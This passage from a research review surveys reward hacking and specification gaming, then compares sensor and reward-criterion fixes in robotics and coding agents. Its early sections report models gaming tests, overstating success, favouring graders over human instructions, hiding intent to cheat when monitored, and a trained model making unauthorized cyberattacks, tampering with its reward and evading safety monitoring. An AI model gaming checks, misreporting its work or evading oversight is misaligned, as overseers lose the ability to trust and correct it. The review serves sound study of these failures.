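Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), collects other figures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real software problems, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce flagged nearly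 2% of records of people's real coding sessions for severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight.

These percentages count different things, so the gap between 2% and 80% is weak evidence of any trend. A customer may want a model to retrieve a known fix, although doing so ruins a test of problem-solving. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

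Rogero also finds no agreement on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less gaming by more capable models.

### Effects beyond the test

Training can reward cheating and so spread it to other situations. For *training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew could be gamed. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Its misbehavior was severe where it could expect a score, but it still behaved well in tests with no clear grader, so a team checking only casual conversations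 would have found nothing wrong.

A model may also learn to aim to satisfy the grader itself. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, trained versions of OpenAI's o3 to hold different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, the model favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

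Companies don't reliably catch such problems before release. After several Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

More training does not necessarily help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any special training, leading models scored well on the visible reward but failed the safety objective. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one. In one world, some apparently safe behaviour was accidental, because the models had misunderstood their surroundings.

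### Which fixes helped

Telling a model not to cheat takes little effort but is unreliable. It cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding tasks by nearly half, yet Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks when told not to. In METR's results on one task, which Rogero reproduces, the usual prompt led to gaming in 80% of runs, a request not to cheat made no difference, and a request to use only the methods the designer intended raised the rate to 95%. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests perhaps 20 runs for each prompt. Chance could account for differences of this size, but the prompts clearly didn't solve the problem.

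Changing the reward itself has had more consistent, if modest, results. When no program can check an answer, developers often have a model grade it against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions. A cheap judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, scores from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell 22 points from their peak.

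Their fix removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. With half the criteria removed, the largest model's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Even with the fix, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. The fix hardly changed the peak score, so stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have produced a better model than training on with the fix, though stopping at the right time requires the expensive judge.

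Closing loopholes also reduces gaming, as Rogero's sources broadly agree, but capable agents look for other routes. When developers at Qwen, a Chinese AI team, blocked some of the commands their agents had used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal an intention to cheat, but if developers then penalize such reasoning in training, the model may keep cheating and hide its intention.

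Developers can also tell the model during training that gaming is allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. The model can then game the reward without learning to disobey. Rogero regards this as one of the more successful fixes, but reports that it has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works. Another option is to retrain a reward model on fresh human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that this slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

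### Tests for a particular system

A team can start by listing what people value about the task and marking which items the criterion scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests watching the unscored items, especially any that use the same time, money or attention as the scored ones. The team can also look for shortcuts to a high score on the scored items, like the paint shaker in Byrnes's example.

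The next step is to use a held-out measure, one that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scores the same programs with a leaky evaluator, which supplies the reward, and a strict one, which is used only for auditing. If 90% of programs pass the leaky evaluator and 60% pass the strict one, a third of the apparent successes are false, assuming that every program that passes the strict evaluator also passes the leaky one.

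The held-out measure has to test for what people want. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models trained on legal reasoning, includes a check on whether a case citation has a plausible volume, year and page number. An invented case can pass, so the check can only filter citations before someone looks up the cases.

People should also inspect the highest-scoring attempts, because a random sample may contain no examples of the problem. If the shop's assistant writes 2,000 answers, about 20 are confident inventions. A random sample of 20 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of them, whereas almost all of the 20 highest-scoring answers will be inventions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking the false-pass rate of a model used as a judge, which is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts.

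Another quick test is to give the system tasks with no legitimate solution, since any passing score on them must be false. Anthropic added such a test to its pre-release checks after the security incidents. Automatically comparing the system with a trusted older policy is less dependable. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors of this kind, and each did little or no better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

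During training, the team should plot the proxy and the audited score together. *Better Call Reward* proposes the correlation between them over a recent window, which should be close to 1 and drifts towards zero or below as gaming sets in. Pan's results suggest caution here, because gamed proxies often stayed strongly correlated with the true reward. A second measure in the same paper compares gains:

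regret gap = gain in proxy − α × gain in true score

The team estimates α from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two scores still move together then. If the proxy rises 2 points for each true point in that period, α is 2. If the proxy later stands 50 points above its starting value and the true score 15 points above its own, the gap is 50 − 2 × 15 = 20 points, which is the part of the proxy's rise with no matching improvement in the true score.

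Yang and colleagues advise against concluding much from the size of the gap between two judges' scores, because one judge may be stricter. A constant bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so opposite trends are much better evidence of gaming, though not proof. The stronger judge may make different mistakes as the answers change, so a person should read some of them before anyone rewrites the criterion.

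A team can also use the audited score to choose which version of the system to keep. But picking the best of 30 saved versions by that score is itself best-of-n selection, with n = 30, so the winner's score will tend to be a little too high. A fresh audit of the chosen version gives a fairer estimate.

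## Improving one part while holding the other fixed

A team that finds both a blind spot in a system's sensors and a loophole in its reward may not know which repair would help more. To find out, it can build four versions of the system, one for each combination of old or new observations with old or new success criteria. All four need the same learning algorithm, training data and computing power. The team then scores each version on how well it does the intended task.

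### Four versions of one system

Let J(observations, criterion) be a version's true performance.

- The gain from better observations alone is J(new, old) − J(old, old).
- The gain from a better criterion alone is J(old, new) − J(old, old).
- The interaction is J(new, new) − J(new, old) − J(old, new) + J(old, old).

The interaction is the gain from making both repairs minus the sum of the gains from making each alone. If it is zero, the team can judge each repair by itself. If it is positive, each repair is worth more once the other is in place, and if it is negative, the repairs overlap or interfere with each other.

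In the two-camera example, true success starts at 0%. Adding the side camera alone leaves it at 0% because the success criterion doesn't use the side view. Changing the criterion alone to require a good side view also leaves it at 0%, because the new rule can't run without the camera. Making both changes, so that the new rule uses the new images, raises true success to 60%. The whole 60-point gain therefore comes from the interaction between the two changes.

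Neither part is the bottleneck in such a case, because improving either one alone gains nothing. A team that tried one repair at a time would abandon both. In the thermostat with cancelling errors, either repair alone makes the result worse, moving the room 3 degrees away from 20, while both together leave it at 20. If J is minus the distance from 20 degrees, the interaction is 0 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 degrees, although the total gain is zero.

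The interaction is also harder to measure than the gain from improving either part alone. If each version succeeds in about half of 100 trials, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a separate gain and 10 for the interaction. With 20 trials per version, these rise to about 16 and 22 points. Random variation in training adds further error to both estimates.

Most published experiments compare only two of the four versions. They can still measure one of the separate gains, provided that nothing else changes.

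### Robots with and without touch

Brooks's complaint about missing touch is now testable, because several groups have built the same robot controller with and without touch sensors. These robots mostly learn by copying demonstrations, so their criterion, resemblance to the demonstrator, stays much the same. *TacPAC* (2026), *τ* (2026), *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) and *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) report these average success rates on tasks that depend on contact:

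| Study | Test | Without touch | Full system with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TacPAC* | 5 tasks, 20 trials each | 22% | 64% |
| *τ* | 4 tasks | 29% | 71% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling* | 5 tasks, 10 trials each | 26% | 70% |
| *ForeTac-VLA* | 4 tasks, 20 trials each | 59% | 95% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. In the *τ* experiments, the robot without touch grasped and picked up the object every time and failed only at the finer work that followed. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average success rate of 80% over five tasks, with 20 trials per policy, for a robot with two kinds of touch sensor. The camera-only versions failed, partly because objects blocked the view.

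The kind of touch a robot can sense matters too. In *Reactive Diffusion Policy* (2025), a robot peeling a cucumber scored 0.95 with full force sensing, but 0.48 when it sensed only the force pressing straight into the surface and not the sideways and twisting forces.

However, much of the gain in the table comes from how the system uses touch. In the *ForeTac-VLA* tests, simply adding the touch readings to the other inputs raised success from 47 to 55 trials out of 80, a difference that chance could easily produce. Connecting the touch readings better to the rest of the network and training it to forecast touch then raised success to 76. In the unified model of vision, touch and action, adding touch as an input raised success by 16 points, to 42%. Training the model to also predict what it would feel next added another 28 points, bringing it to 70%.

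The measured gain also depends on the baseline. *TacPAC* reports 36% for π0.5, which never lifted an object on request in the RoboJEPA trials but here beat one rival that had touch. The full system's gain is 42 points over the robot's own camera-only version and 28 points over π0.5.

*TacInno* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which the researchers replaced trained policies' touch readings with a fixed image of no contact. They ran each policy 100 times on each of two lifting tasks. Their own policy's success rate fell from 88% to 0% at lifting a can and from 78% to 8% at lifting a bottle. The success rate of a rival policy, FTP-1, fell only from 94% to 80% with the can and rose from 61% to 77% with the bottle.

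The policy that collapsed had learned to rely on touch, as the woman with numb fingers had. Its collapse doesn't show that the task requires touch, since FTP-1 lifted both objects in more than three quarters of its trials without touch. To learn how much a sense helps, a team has to train one version of the policy without that sense from the start.

More readings don't always help. *CoRA-VTLA* (2026) compares two kinds of memory for a robot. One records only changes in pressure and force, while the other also records the robot's commands and movements. The robot succeeded in 110 of 150 scenes with the simpler memory and 102 with the richer one. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, though the difference may also be chance. Differences between learners can matter more than differences in what they sense. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports an average of 77.5% on six simulated tasks for its own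 policy and 45.2% for the strongest comparable rival, although both had touch.

All these groups were building touch systems and mostly chose tasks where contact matters. Their results are good evidence that senses limit robots on such tasks, but little evidence about other tasks, such as folding towels. Because the robots mostly copied people, the trials measure acquired skill more than autonomous improvement.

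### Coding agents that can see their work

A coding agent can read its program's error messages without seeing the page or game that the program displays. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) took an agent that builds websites from written instructions and gave it ways to look at those sites, adding them one at a time. The test used 101 instructions, with 647 checks of whether the sites worked.

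| Feedback to the agent | Working functions | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from running the code | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Adding screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Adding a program that clicks through the site | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Adding a return to earlier versions and a choice of the best | 52.6% | 3.8 |

Screenshots improved how the sites looked but hardly changed whether they worked. In the last row, the agent gets no new observations. It only uses scores it already has to choose between versions, yet this gained 2.7 points.

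Other experiments also found small gains in function from adding sight. *Coding with Eyes* (2026) reports that an agent building graphical interfaces completed 24.8% of tasks from text alone, 27.6% when it could see the interface while looking for bugs, and 28.3% when it also had a screenshot while fixing them. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write code to draw pictures for 200 prompts. It satisfied 83.0% of a checklist of requested objects, counts and positions without seeing the canvas, and 85.6% when it could look after each step. The checklist doesn't measure realism, which sight might have improved more.

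Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SWE*, found much larger effects, and also where they came from. They gave models 105 software repair tasks, first with access only to the code and then with screenshots and a mouse and keyboard as well. The same hidden tests judged both versions. In some tasks, the instructions and code defined the correct behaviour. In others, the model had to work it out from material such as a drawing inside the application. Averaged over eight models, the success rates were:

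| Type of software | Where the requirement was | Tasks | Code only | With the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Instructions and code | 22 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Web | Application material | 14 | 8.9% | 50.9% |
| Games | Instructions and code | 20 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Games | Application material | 9 | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Server operations | Application material | 20 | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Mobile | Application material | 20 | 0.6% | 39.4% |

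The experiment changed only the agent's access, but most of the benefit seems to have come from learning what the software was supposed to do. When the models already had that information, sight didn't improve their results on average, but the effect varied by model. Of the 22 web tasks of that kind, GPT-6 Astra solved six without sight and twelve with it, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from three to none. Both camps can claim the results on the other tasks as support, because the agent lacked the sense it needed to perceive its success criterion.

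### Changing only the goal

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, kept the agent and its tools the same and changed the goal they gave it. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter language model called Qwen3.8-27B, could retrain itself and rewrite much of its harness, the software that runs the model and records its work. Each accepted version carried out the next round of improvement, for up to ten rounds of three hours each.

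Under the open goal, the agent chose what to improve. Under a capability goal, the instructions named a broad area, such as completing unfamiliar tasks on a command line. In the third setting, the instructions named a benchmark, and the agent could request its scores on that benchmark. The researchers tested the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks, three tries each), SimpleQA (500 factual questions) and AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems).

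| Test | At the start | Open goal | Matching capability goal | Benchmark feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

Switching from the open goal to a capability goal isolates the effect of the success criterion fairly well, because only the stated objective differs and the agent receives no benchmark scores in either case. With the capability goal, scores were 5.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 10.8 points higher on SimpleQA, but 3.4 points lower on AIME.

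Luck could account for much of the apparent benefit of clearer goals on Terminal-Bench. The self-improving agent solved 8, 13 and 16 of the 89 tasks as the goal became clearer, but each result comes from a single run. When Qu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra improve the same starting system from outside, the order reversed, with scores of 11.2%, 9.0% and 6.7%. The self-improving agent's highest AIME score, 70.0%, came from the run whose goal was command-line work.

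The SimpleQA differences are harder to dismiss. With the knowledge goal, the agent first rewrote its harness, which raised its score from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained on them, reaching 88%. Meanwhile, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, despite instructions to preserve its other abilities. The drop to 65.6% with benchmark feedback has no clear explanation. However, the control software accepted any version that ran, so nothing outside the agent filtered out harmful changes.

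A benchmark defines success for the agent, and its scores let the agent observe whether its last change worked. Either the criterion or the observation could explain the rise from 14.6% to 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, if the rise is real. A run that named the benchmark but withheld its scores would help separate the two effects.

Many published comparisons change a system's senses and its success criteria together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the website experiment, the agent received each screenshot along with another model's description, suggestions and score, so this feedback may have improved the site's appearance as much as the screenshot did. The robot that learned to predict its own touch readings used those readings both as input and to check its predictions.

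### Rubrics and reward code

Experiments on reward design can hold the agent's observations still more easily. In *DexTaG* (2026), a simulated robot hand learns to follow recorded human movements with a marker pen and a hammer. Every version of the policy receives touch readings, and the researchers vary only how touch enters the reward. The figures are average completion of the movement over five training runs:

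| Reward from touch | Marker pen | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| Fingertips near the object, with contact estimated from distance | 48.6% | 29.9% |
| Fingertips near the object, with contact measured by touch | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| The same, plus a match to the human pattern of contact | 87.5% | 76.8% |

As with the side camera, most of the sensors' benefit came from using their readings in the reward. The comparison is imperfect because the first two versions also removed a recording of human touch from the value function's inputs.

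*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that models learn when their written answers are graded against a rubric during training. It traces this kind of training to work in 2025. The researchers also built a testbed that plants a known bias in the grader, so they can watch the policy discover it.

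*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that is incomplete. Using a stronger grader greatly reduced cheating that exploited grading errors, but didn't eliminate it or fix gaps in the rubric. Graders following the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. All of them could read the full answers, so missing criteria explain the disagreement better than missing evidence does.

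In robotics, language models also write the reward as a program. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. The language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a policy with each, and the best reward function becomes the starting point for the next round (*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with the robots' observations unchanged.

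Even this may change more than the criterion, because a new reward program may read a fact about the simulation that the old one ignored. In some rounds of the method in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025), the language model chooses which facts the reward may read. In others, it keeps those facts and writes a new formula. *R²E* (2026), a successor, divides the model's work into roles that balance trying new rewards against cautiously refining good ones. It leaves open when the search should stop. All these searches need a trustworthy measure of success to compare candidates, so people must define what the reward should achieve before the searches can improve it.

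### Two studies with all four versions

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, ran the two-by-two comparison on five simulated tasks. A language model wrote one program that computed the agent's observations from the simulator's state and another that computed its reward. The researchers ran separate searches of 30 candidates each, letting the model rewrite only the observation program, only the reward program, or both, and compared the results with the original system. They then retrained the best design ten times and measured how often the agent completed the task.

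Three of the tasks took place in a grid of squares, where observations mattered more. When the agent had to put one object next to another, changing the reward alone achieved 19%, while changing both programs achieved 99%. A new observation program alone had also reached 99% during the search. In a longer task through several rooms, changing the reward alone achieved 1% and changing both achieved 85%. The 85% may reflect luck, since three of five repeats of the joint search never got above 10%.

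The pattern was reversed in a task where a robot arm had to follow a moving point. The original system scored 0%, new observations alone 0%, a new reward alone 70%, and both together 45%, so the interaction was about 45 − 0 − 70 + 0 = −25 points. Jaswal and colleagues attribute this to needlessly complicated observations. The comparison is also less controlled than the formula assumes, because the joint search had to write two programs in the same number of attempts and didn't reuse the programs from the separate searches.

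The setup partly determined the arm's result, because the arm's original observations already contained the simulator's state. A new program could rearrange that information but not add to it. In the grid, by contrast, the agent originally saw only a seven-by-seven patch of a larger world. The reward program could read the simulator's state throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of changing what the policy can observe, but not of limiting what the verifier can read.

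Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, also had a language model write rewards and observations, this time for small teams of simulated agents. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. In the other, each of two agents had to guide its partner to a landmark. The researchers used three standard learning algorithms, called MAPPO, VDN and QMIX, and measured the share of landmarks covered:

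| Task and algorithm | Neither | New reward | New observations | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out, MAPPO | 24.0% | 32.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% | −8.0 |
| Spreading out, VDN | 38.0% | 36.6% | 58.0% | 58.0% | +1.4 |
| Spreading out, QMIX | 24.0% | 34.6% | 34.0% | 48.0% | +3.4 |
| Guiding, MAPPO | 23.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | −1.0 |
| Guiding, QMIX | 29.0% | 31.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% | −2.1 |

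These five rows don't support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In four of the rows, adding the new reward to the new observations changed nothing. The guiding task with VDN may be an exception, since coverage rose from 23% to 38% with the new reward and to 83% with both changes. The combined gain there exceeds the sum of the separate gains if the new observations alone achieve less than 68%.

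In this study, the language model's program calculated new observations, such as distances, from what the agents already observed, so no new sensors were needed. Some of the program's benefit may therefore come from making existing information easier to learn from, and a better learning algorithm might have achieved the same gain.

Together with the one-sided experiments, these results suggest that observations matter most when the agent cannot otherwise see decisive information, as in contact-heavy handling, the grid tasks, and software whose requirements appear only on a screen. A better reward helped most when the policy already had the information it needed, as with the arm and the simulated hand. This pattern is roughly what one would expect. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that researchers chose to demonstrate a particular method.

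Neither of the full comparisons began with a criterion that favoured the wrong outcome. In the study of the grid and the arm, for example, the original reward was correct but was given only on success, so the new reward made the right goal easier to learn. The Covid simulation by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt started from a flawed criterion. Repeating its testing runs with political cost included in the reward would complete the two-by-two comparison.

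## A worked diagnosis of a household robot that stopped improving

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that kept changing itself for weeks without getting better at its task. Coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The robot had to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, clearing the shelf first if other items stood on it. None of its 486 completed attempts succeeded.

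### Who could change what

A Python program divided the fridge task into roughly fifteen steps, such as finding the top shelf, approaching a jar and grasping it. Each step ran a skill, and skills could call outside models, for example one that outlines objects in an image.

| Part | What it did | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task program | Put the steps in order | An orchestration agent |
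| Skills | Found objects, approached them, grasped, moved the arm | A proposer agent |
| Outside models | Outlined objects, estimated depth, planned motion | A research agent, at the proposer's request |
| Routing | Chose between versions of a skill | An automatic fit to logged results |
| Harness | Judged steps, tested changes, kept the agents' memory, described the robot's motors | People only |

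All three agents ran on OpenAI models, first GPT-5.6 Sol and, from round 76, GPT-6 Astra. People could repair the harness but could not write a skill, a program or the code that connects a model to the robot. The robot never called the agents' own models while it worked.

In each round, an evaluator with access to the simulator's exact state judged every step and gave a short diagnosis, such as "no grasp contact". The proposer received the diagnosis and camera images from the start and end of the failed step, then wrote a code change. One test replayed the recorded failure with the new code. Another ran the old and new code side by side on fresh scenes, and on a separate task that the proposer never saw. Changes that passed took effect in the next round.

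Wang later added two simpler tasks. The robot never put an item in a cabinet in 256 attempts. It got an item into a sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those the program had already failed an earlier step. Typically, the gripper had opened in the wrong place and the object fell into the sink by chance. Yet 57 skill changes passed every test, so passing the tests poorly predicted success at the task.

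### Targets out of view

The check on observation has to cover three observers here. The robot had cameras on its head and wrist, the evaluator had the simulator's state, and the proposer depended heavily on the evaluator's diagnoses.

The condiments started outside every camera's view, and the instructions didn't mention this. The robot's object finder confidently identified similar-looking items as the target, and the proposer tried to re-rank them. People then changed the evaluator to report when no camera could see the target. The proposer responded by requesting a model that chooses where to look next. It also found a bug in its planner, which treated the robot's own starting position as an obstacle. By round 16, the robot searched whenever it could not see its target.

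The cameras stayed the same throughout. The proposer had lacked information, and once it had that information, the robot could move to get the view it was missing. But in the last round, one of the sink scenes still failed with its target out of view.

### Finding the top shelf

The top shelf was harder to find. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, finds shelves but does not identify the top one. Florence-2, which accepts longer descriptions, marked diffuse areas covering several shelves. The proposer could only write code, so it tried to define "top" with geometric rules. The skill for finding regions grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it relied on an object finder with 5,032 lines and 48 more thresholds. In 27 attempts to repair one recurring failure, the new code each time fixed the same one of the two recorded scenes but not the other. Three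 of the four fridge scenes failed at this step in every one of the last twenty rounds.

Wang's measurements suggest that the robot's cameras captured enough evidence but its software misread the images, though four scenes can't settle the question. A robot standing beside the open fridge sees almost nothing of the top shelf except the items on it. Those items covered about 3,000 pixels in one scene, 1,273 and 292 in two others, and only 45 in the last. The code always fixed the scene with 45 pixels and never fixed the one with 3,000.

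A direct check supports the same diagnosis. Wang gave recorded images to Qwen2.5-VL, a fairly small vision-language model (one that interprets a picture and a sentence together). It correctly located "the top shelf" and "the shelf below" in all four views tried, taking about a second each time. So the camera images contained the information needed to identify each shelf, and the first repair to try is a different perception model.

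The proposer was a vision-language model and had seen images of these failures, so it could probably tell which shelf was on top, but it could give the robot only code. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a design without this limit, in which an agent looks at the current scene and chooses the robot's next tool call. In Wang's system, the research agent eventually installed vision-language models after a person suggested them. But it registered them in a category that no skill used, and the robot never called any of the eleven models that first appeared in rounds 114 to 121.

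### Parking on the surface of a sphere

The success criteria had faults too. Before grasping an object, the robot had to park where its arm could reach it. For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the arm's base. The approach skill learned to park with the target right at that limit, and Wang found 276 recorded successes between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. From there, the arm could not reach far enough to grasp the target. This is in effect specification gaming, although the agent had only met the criterion it was given.

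The harness also misdescribed the robot. It left out the torso lift, the only mechanism that could bring the top shelf within reach, and proposers reported the omission 34 times. It gave the base's speed as 0.0016 metres per step, but the measured speed was 0.037, 23 times as fast. Early on, the evaluator failed to match "refrigerator" with "fridge" and accepted a point on the front lip of the lower shelf as the top shelf.

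The tests for accepting changes were also success criteria, and they wrongly rejected some changes and wrongly accepted others. A change had to fix at least 60% of the recorded cases of a failure, but most failures had only one or two recorded cases, so fixing one of two was not enough. The tests rejected 119 changes that had fixed at least one case. Between rounds 40 and 65, they accepted 22 changes that had not won any comparisons on fresh scenes, because the old code already did well on those scenes and the required improvement was therefore zero. Chance also affected the comparisons. When Wang reran 36 in which the old and new code had differed, 16 gave a different result.

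People replaced the sphere, corrected the descriptions and rewrote the tests, and the fridge task still never succeeded. Bad criteria had misdirected the agents for many rounds, but they can't fully explain the failure.

### Three conditions for a useful change

Wang argues that an accepted change helps only if three conditions hold:

- **Representability:** the evidence given to the agent shows the failure and attributes it to the real cause.
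- **Expressibility:** a fix exists among the things the agent may change.
- **Resolvability:** the tests can tell a better change from a worse one in the situations where the change matters.

Ordinary software meets these conditions almost automatically. A failed test usually points to its cause, the fix lies in code that the agent can edit, and rerunning the test is quick and gives the same answer. In the robot's case, Wang judged them as follows:

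| Problem | Representable | Expressible | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target out of view | After a repair to the harness | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the top shelf | After a repair to the harness | No | No |
| Keeping hold of an object | No | Yes | No |
| Parking within reach | No | Yes | Yes |
| Getting requested models into use | No | Yes | No |

The agents solved only the problem of targets out of view, where all three conditions eventually held.

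The conditions involve both senses and success criteria. Representability is about what the proposer observes, but many of its observations were the evaluator's verdicts, so a faulty criterion could reach it as a false observation. Even a true verdict could mislead it. When the arm stopped short of an object, the evaluator correctly reported "no grasp contact", which led the proposer to work on the grasp when the fault lay in the movement before it. Resolvability can fail because a test's threshold is badly chosen, which is a fault in the criterion, or because too few trials reach the relevant step, which is a lack of observations.

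Expressibility concerns which actions are available, so it fits neither side of the debate. Here the actions that mattered were the coding agent's rather than the robot's. Wang says that the proposer could not switch to a different kind of model, but it could ask for new models, and it mostly asked for improvements to the one it had. The harness then lost many of these requests by treating 88 proposals that contained requests as ordinary code and recording them as failed attempts. Of these proposals, 46 were about finding regions in the fridge. The proposer later declined 15 times to work on the problem because its records showed that it had already asked. The harness caused much of this, but a better agent might have questioned the model sooner.

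### Why repairs to later steps disappear

Long tasks add a difficulty of their own. Let pⱼ be the probability that step j succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. A task with m steps then succeeds with probability

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities, so the steps need not be independent. Suppose a repair raises pⱼ by Δpⱼ and leaves the other probabilities alone. Subtracting the old product from the new one gives

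ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

The first bracket is the chance of reaching step j, and the second is the chance of finishing the task after it, so the gain at one step is discounted by both.

Take a task of 15 steps in which the first works 40% of the time and each of the others 90%. The robot completes the whole task in 0.4 × 0.9¹⁴, or 9.2%, of its attempts. Two repairs of the same size have different effects:

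| Repair | Chance of reaching the step | Chance of finishing after it | Gain in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, from 0.4 to 0.5 | 100% | 22.9% | 2.3 points |
| Step 10, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 17.2% | 59.0% | 1.0 point |

Repairing step 1 gains more because step 1 was less reliable, not because it comes first. The formula can also be written ΔS = S × Δpⱼ / pⱼ, which does not depend on the step's position. If step 10 worked 40% of the time and step 1 worked 90% of the time, raising step 10's success rate by 0.1 would add the 2.3 points.

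A step's position affects how much evidence a team can collect about it. In 100 attempts at the task in the table, about 60 fail at step 1 and fewer than two fail at step 10, because only 17 reach it. The proposer therefore has few failures at step 10 to learn from, and few attempts can show whether a change improved that step. Wang calls this "frontier lock" because learning stays fixed on the first step that often fails.

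The fridge robot fits the pattern. From round 66 on, 57% of its attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and only 0.9% passed the first five steps. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception. In round 118, a new grasping skill beat the old one in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, yet the robot failed all of its next 60 attempts at the three tasks.

The choice of scenes made the shortage of evidence worse. The robot practised on the same four starting scenes for each task, and from round 90 to round 102 its results on the fridge and cabinet tasks did not change. Wang recommends two remedies that were not part of the experiment. One is to spend part of each round on new scenes. The other is to begin some tests partway through the task, with the simulator arranging the robot and objects as if the earlier steps had worked.

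### How much the people did

People made 113 numbered repairs to the harness, about twice as many as the skill changes the agents got accepted. Most of these repairs changed what the agents were told, what they remembered or what they were rewarded for. The agents sometimes found the faults first. When a proposer declined to change a skill and explained why, its explanation often identified a real bug in the harness that it had no permission to fix.

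The robot therefore improved autonomously only in a narrow sense, because people kept correcting the system that judged its skills, though not the skills themselves. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also improve how they improve, and finds few robots or other embodied agents that do.

Small details of the harness had large effects. In rounds 93 and 94, none of eight attempts produced a code edit. Wang then changed one paragraph of the proposer's instructions, and in round 96 eleven of twelve attempts produced one. More reasoning effort made no visible difference. These comparisons are only suggestive, because other things changed over the same period.

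Wang reports one run in one simulated kitchen, with no repeats and no ablations (runs that remove or replace one part to measure its effect). The agents' models, the harness and the outside models all changed during the run. The records show how particular faults arose, but not how much each one hurt performance.

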